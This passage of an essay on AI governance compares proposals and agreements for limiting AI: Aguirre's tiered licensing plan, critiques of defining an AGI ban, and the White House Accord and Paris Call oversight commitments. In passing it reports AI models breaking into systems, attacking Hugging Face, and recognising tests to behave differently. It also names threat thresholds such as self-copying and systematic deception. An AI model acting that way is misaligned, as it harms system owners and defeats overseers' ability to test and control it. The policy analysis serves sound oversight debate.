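| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
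| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, a permanent off-switch and other safeguards |
| 4 | Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The table would allow a developer to build AGI if the developer stayed under the computing limits and could guarantee control. Aguirre expects that companies could not meet this standard for now and so would choose not to try.

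Aguirre's definition of "passive" requires a system to be very limited in its ability to act alone "even under modest modification". This is a serious difficulty because, according to Barak, modest modification is enough to turn a general language model into an agent. Aguirre listed GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, but few of today's leading models would pass the same test, even in a product that only answers questions. The general oracles he wants to keep might therefore need a new kind of model, such as Bengio's, or a guarantee that nobody outside the company could modify them.

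The plan would probably also restrict products that already exist. Aguirre counts OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, as strong in intelligence, and GPT-4 as strong in generality. A coding agent built on a 2026 model very probably has both strengths, along with strong autonomy, which would put it in tier 3. A government that adopted the plan would have to make companies withdraw such products until they could supply the guarantees. Aguirre himself warns that reversing course is exceedingly difficult after a system has spread.

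### What a ban would have to define

Some campaigners avoid these details by proposing to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernández objects that a ban defined by outcome takes effect too late, because nobody could enforce it after an extinction. She wants the law to prohibit the earlier steps, as nuclear agreements do with thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. As illustrations of thresholds for AI, she suggests the abilities to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

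Her objection doesn't fully apply to a ban on systems that *could* cause extinction, since a regulator might act on a forecast of that danger. But people who disagree about the danger would also disagree about which systems the ban covered, and a company would have good reason to dispute the forecast in court.

*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) asks whether vague definitions are a fatal problem, since the law uses them all the time. Hernández replies that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial, but might not survive one about AGI. She also expects companies to treat an AI ban as they treat tax law, staying within its wording while defeating most of its purpose. If the penalty is only a fine, they can count it as a business expense. The European Union's AI Act already prohibits certain uses of AI, but she points out that a company may still develop those systems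 internally.

She is right that limits on computing are a blunt substitute that policymakers will choose because computing is easy to measure. But her own alternative, limits on abilities, is much harder to check than a limit on plutonium, which an inspector can weigh. A model's abilities depend on the software around it, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same test showed, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Limits on abilities fit the danger better but would leave more room for argument than computing limits, which can be enforced even though they miss part of the danger. Using both, as Aguirre proposes, seems more sensible than waiting for one perfect definition.

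The Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 appeal for a conditional ban, leaves the definition of superintelligence for later. It sets no threshold and does not specify who would enforce the ban. The ban also would not limit AI to tools. It would allow an autonomous agent as capable as a good human professional but prohibit a passive program that far outperformed everyone at almost everything. The short text has helped unite people who would probably disagree about a more precise one.

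### What companies and governments have signed

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, each company agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.

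That promise is the closest the Accord comes to limiting autonomy, and it covers only what an agent does without authorisation. An agent with permission to use a system could work in it for months without anyone approving any of its steps. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the Accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and does not specify who will choose the auditors.

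France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

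| | Limits capability? | Limits generality? | Limits autonomy? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's plan | Yes, through computing limits and licences | Yes, in combination with the other two | Yes, in combination with the other two | Proposal |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Yes, but only far above human level | Only as part of superintelligence | No | Public appeal |
| White House Accord | No, companies monitor it | No | Only unintended access to systems | Voluntary |
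| Paris Call | No, testing "where appropriate" | No | No | No deadlines or common limits |

The Accord commits its signatories, which include Google and Meta, to more specific oversight. The Paris Call has the support of more governments and covers warnings between them. Both are designed to make general, autonomous systems safer, on the assumption that companies will keep building them. Better auditing could well prevent more break-ins like those of the summer, but a company could comply fully with both agreements and still release an AGI.

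Stricter rules have some support inside the industry. Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and in September Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while Altman and Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. OpenAI did pause some training after its models attacked Hugging Face, so companies can stop when something visibly goes wrong.

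The Accord states that turning its commitments into law may eventually make sense. Reuters reported in December that the six companies must have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could specify which actions an agent needs a person's approval to take, though the Accord doesn't require this.
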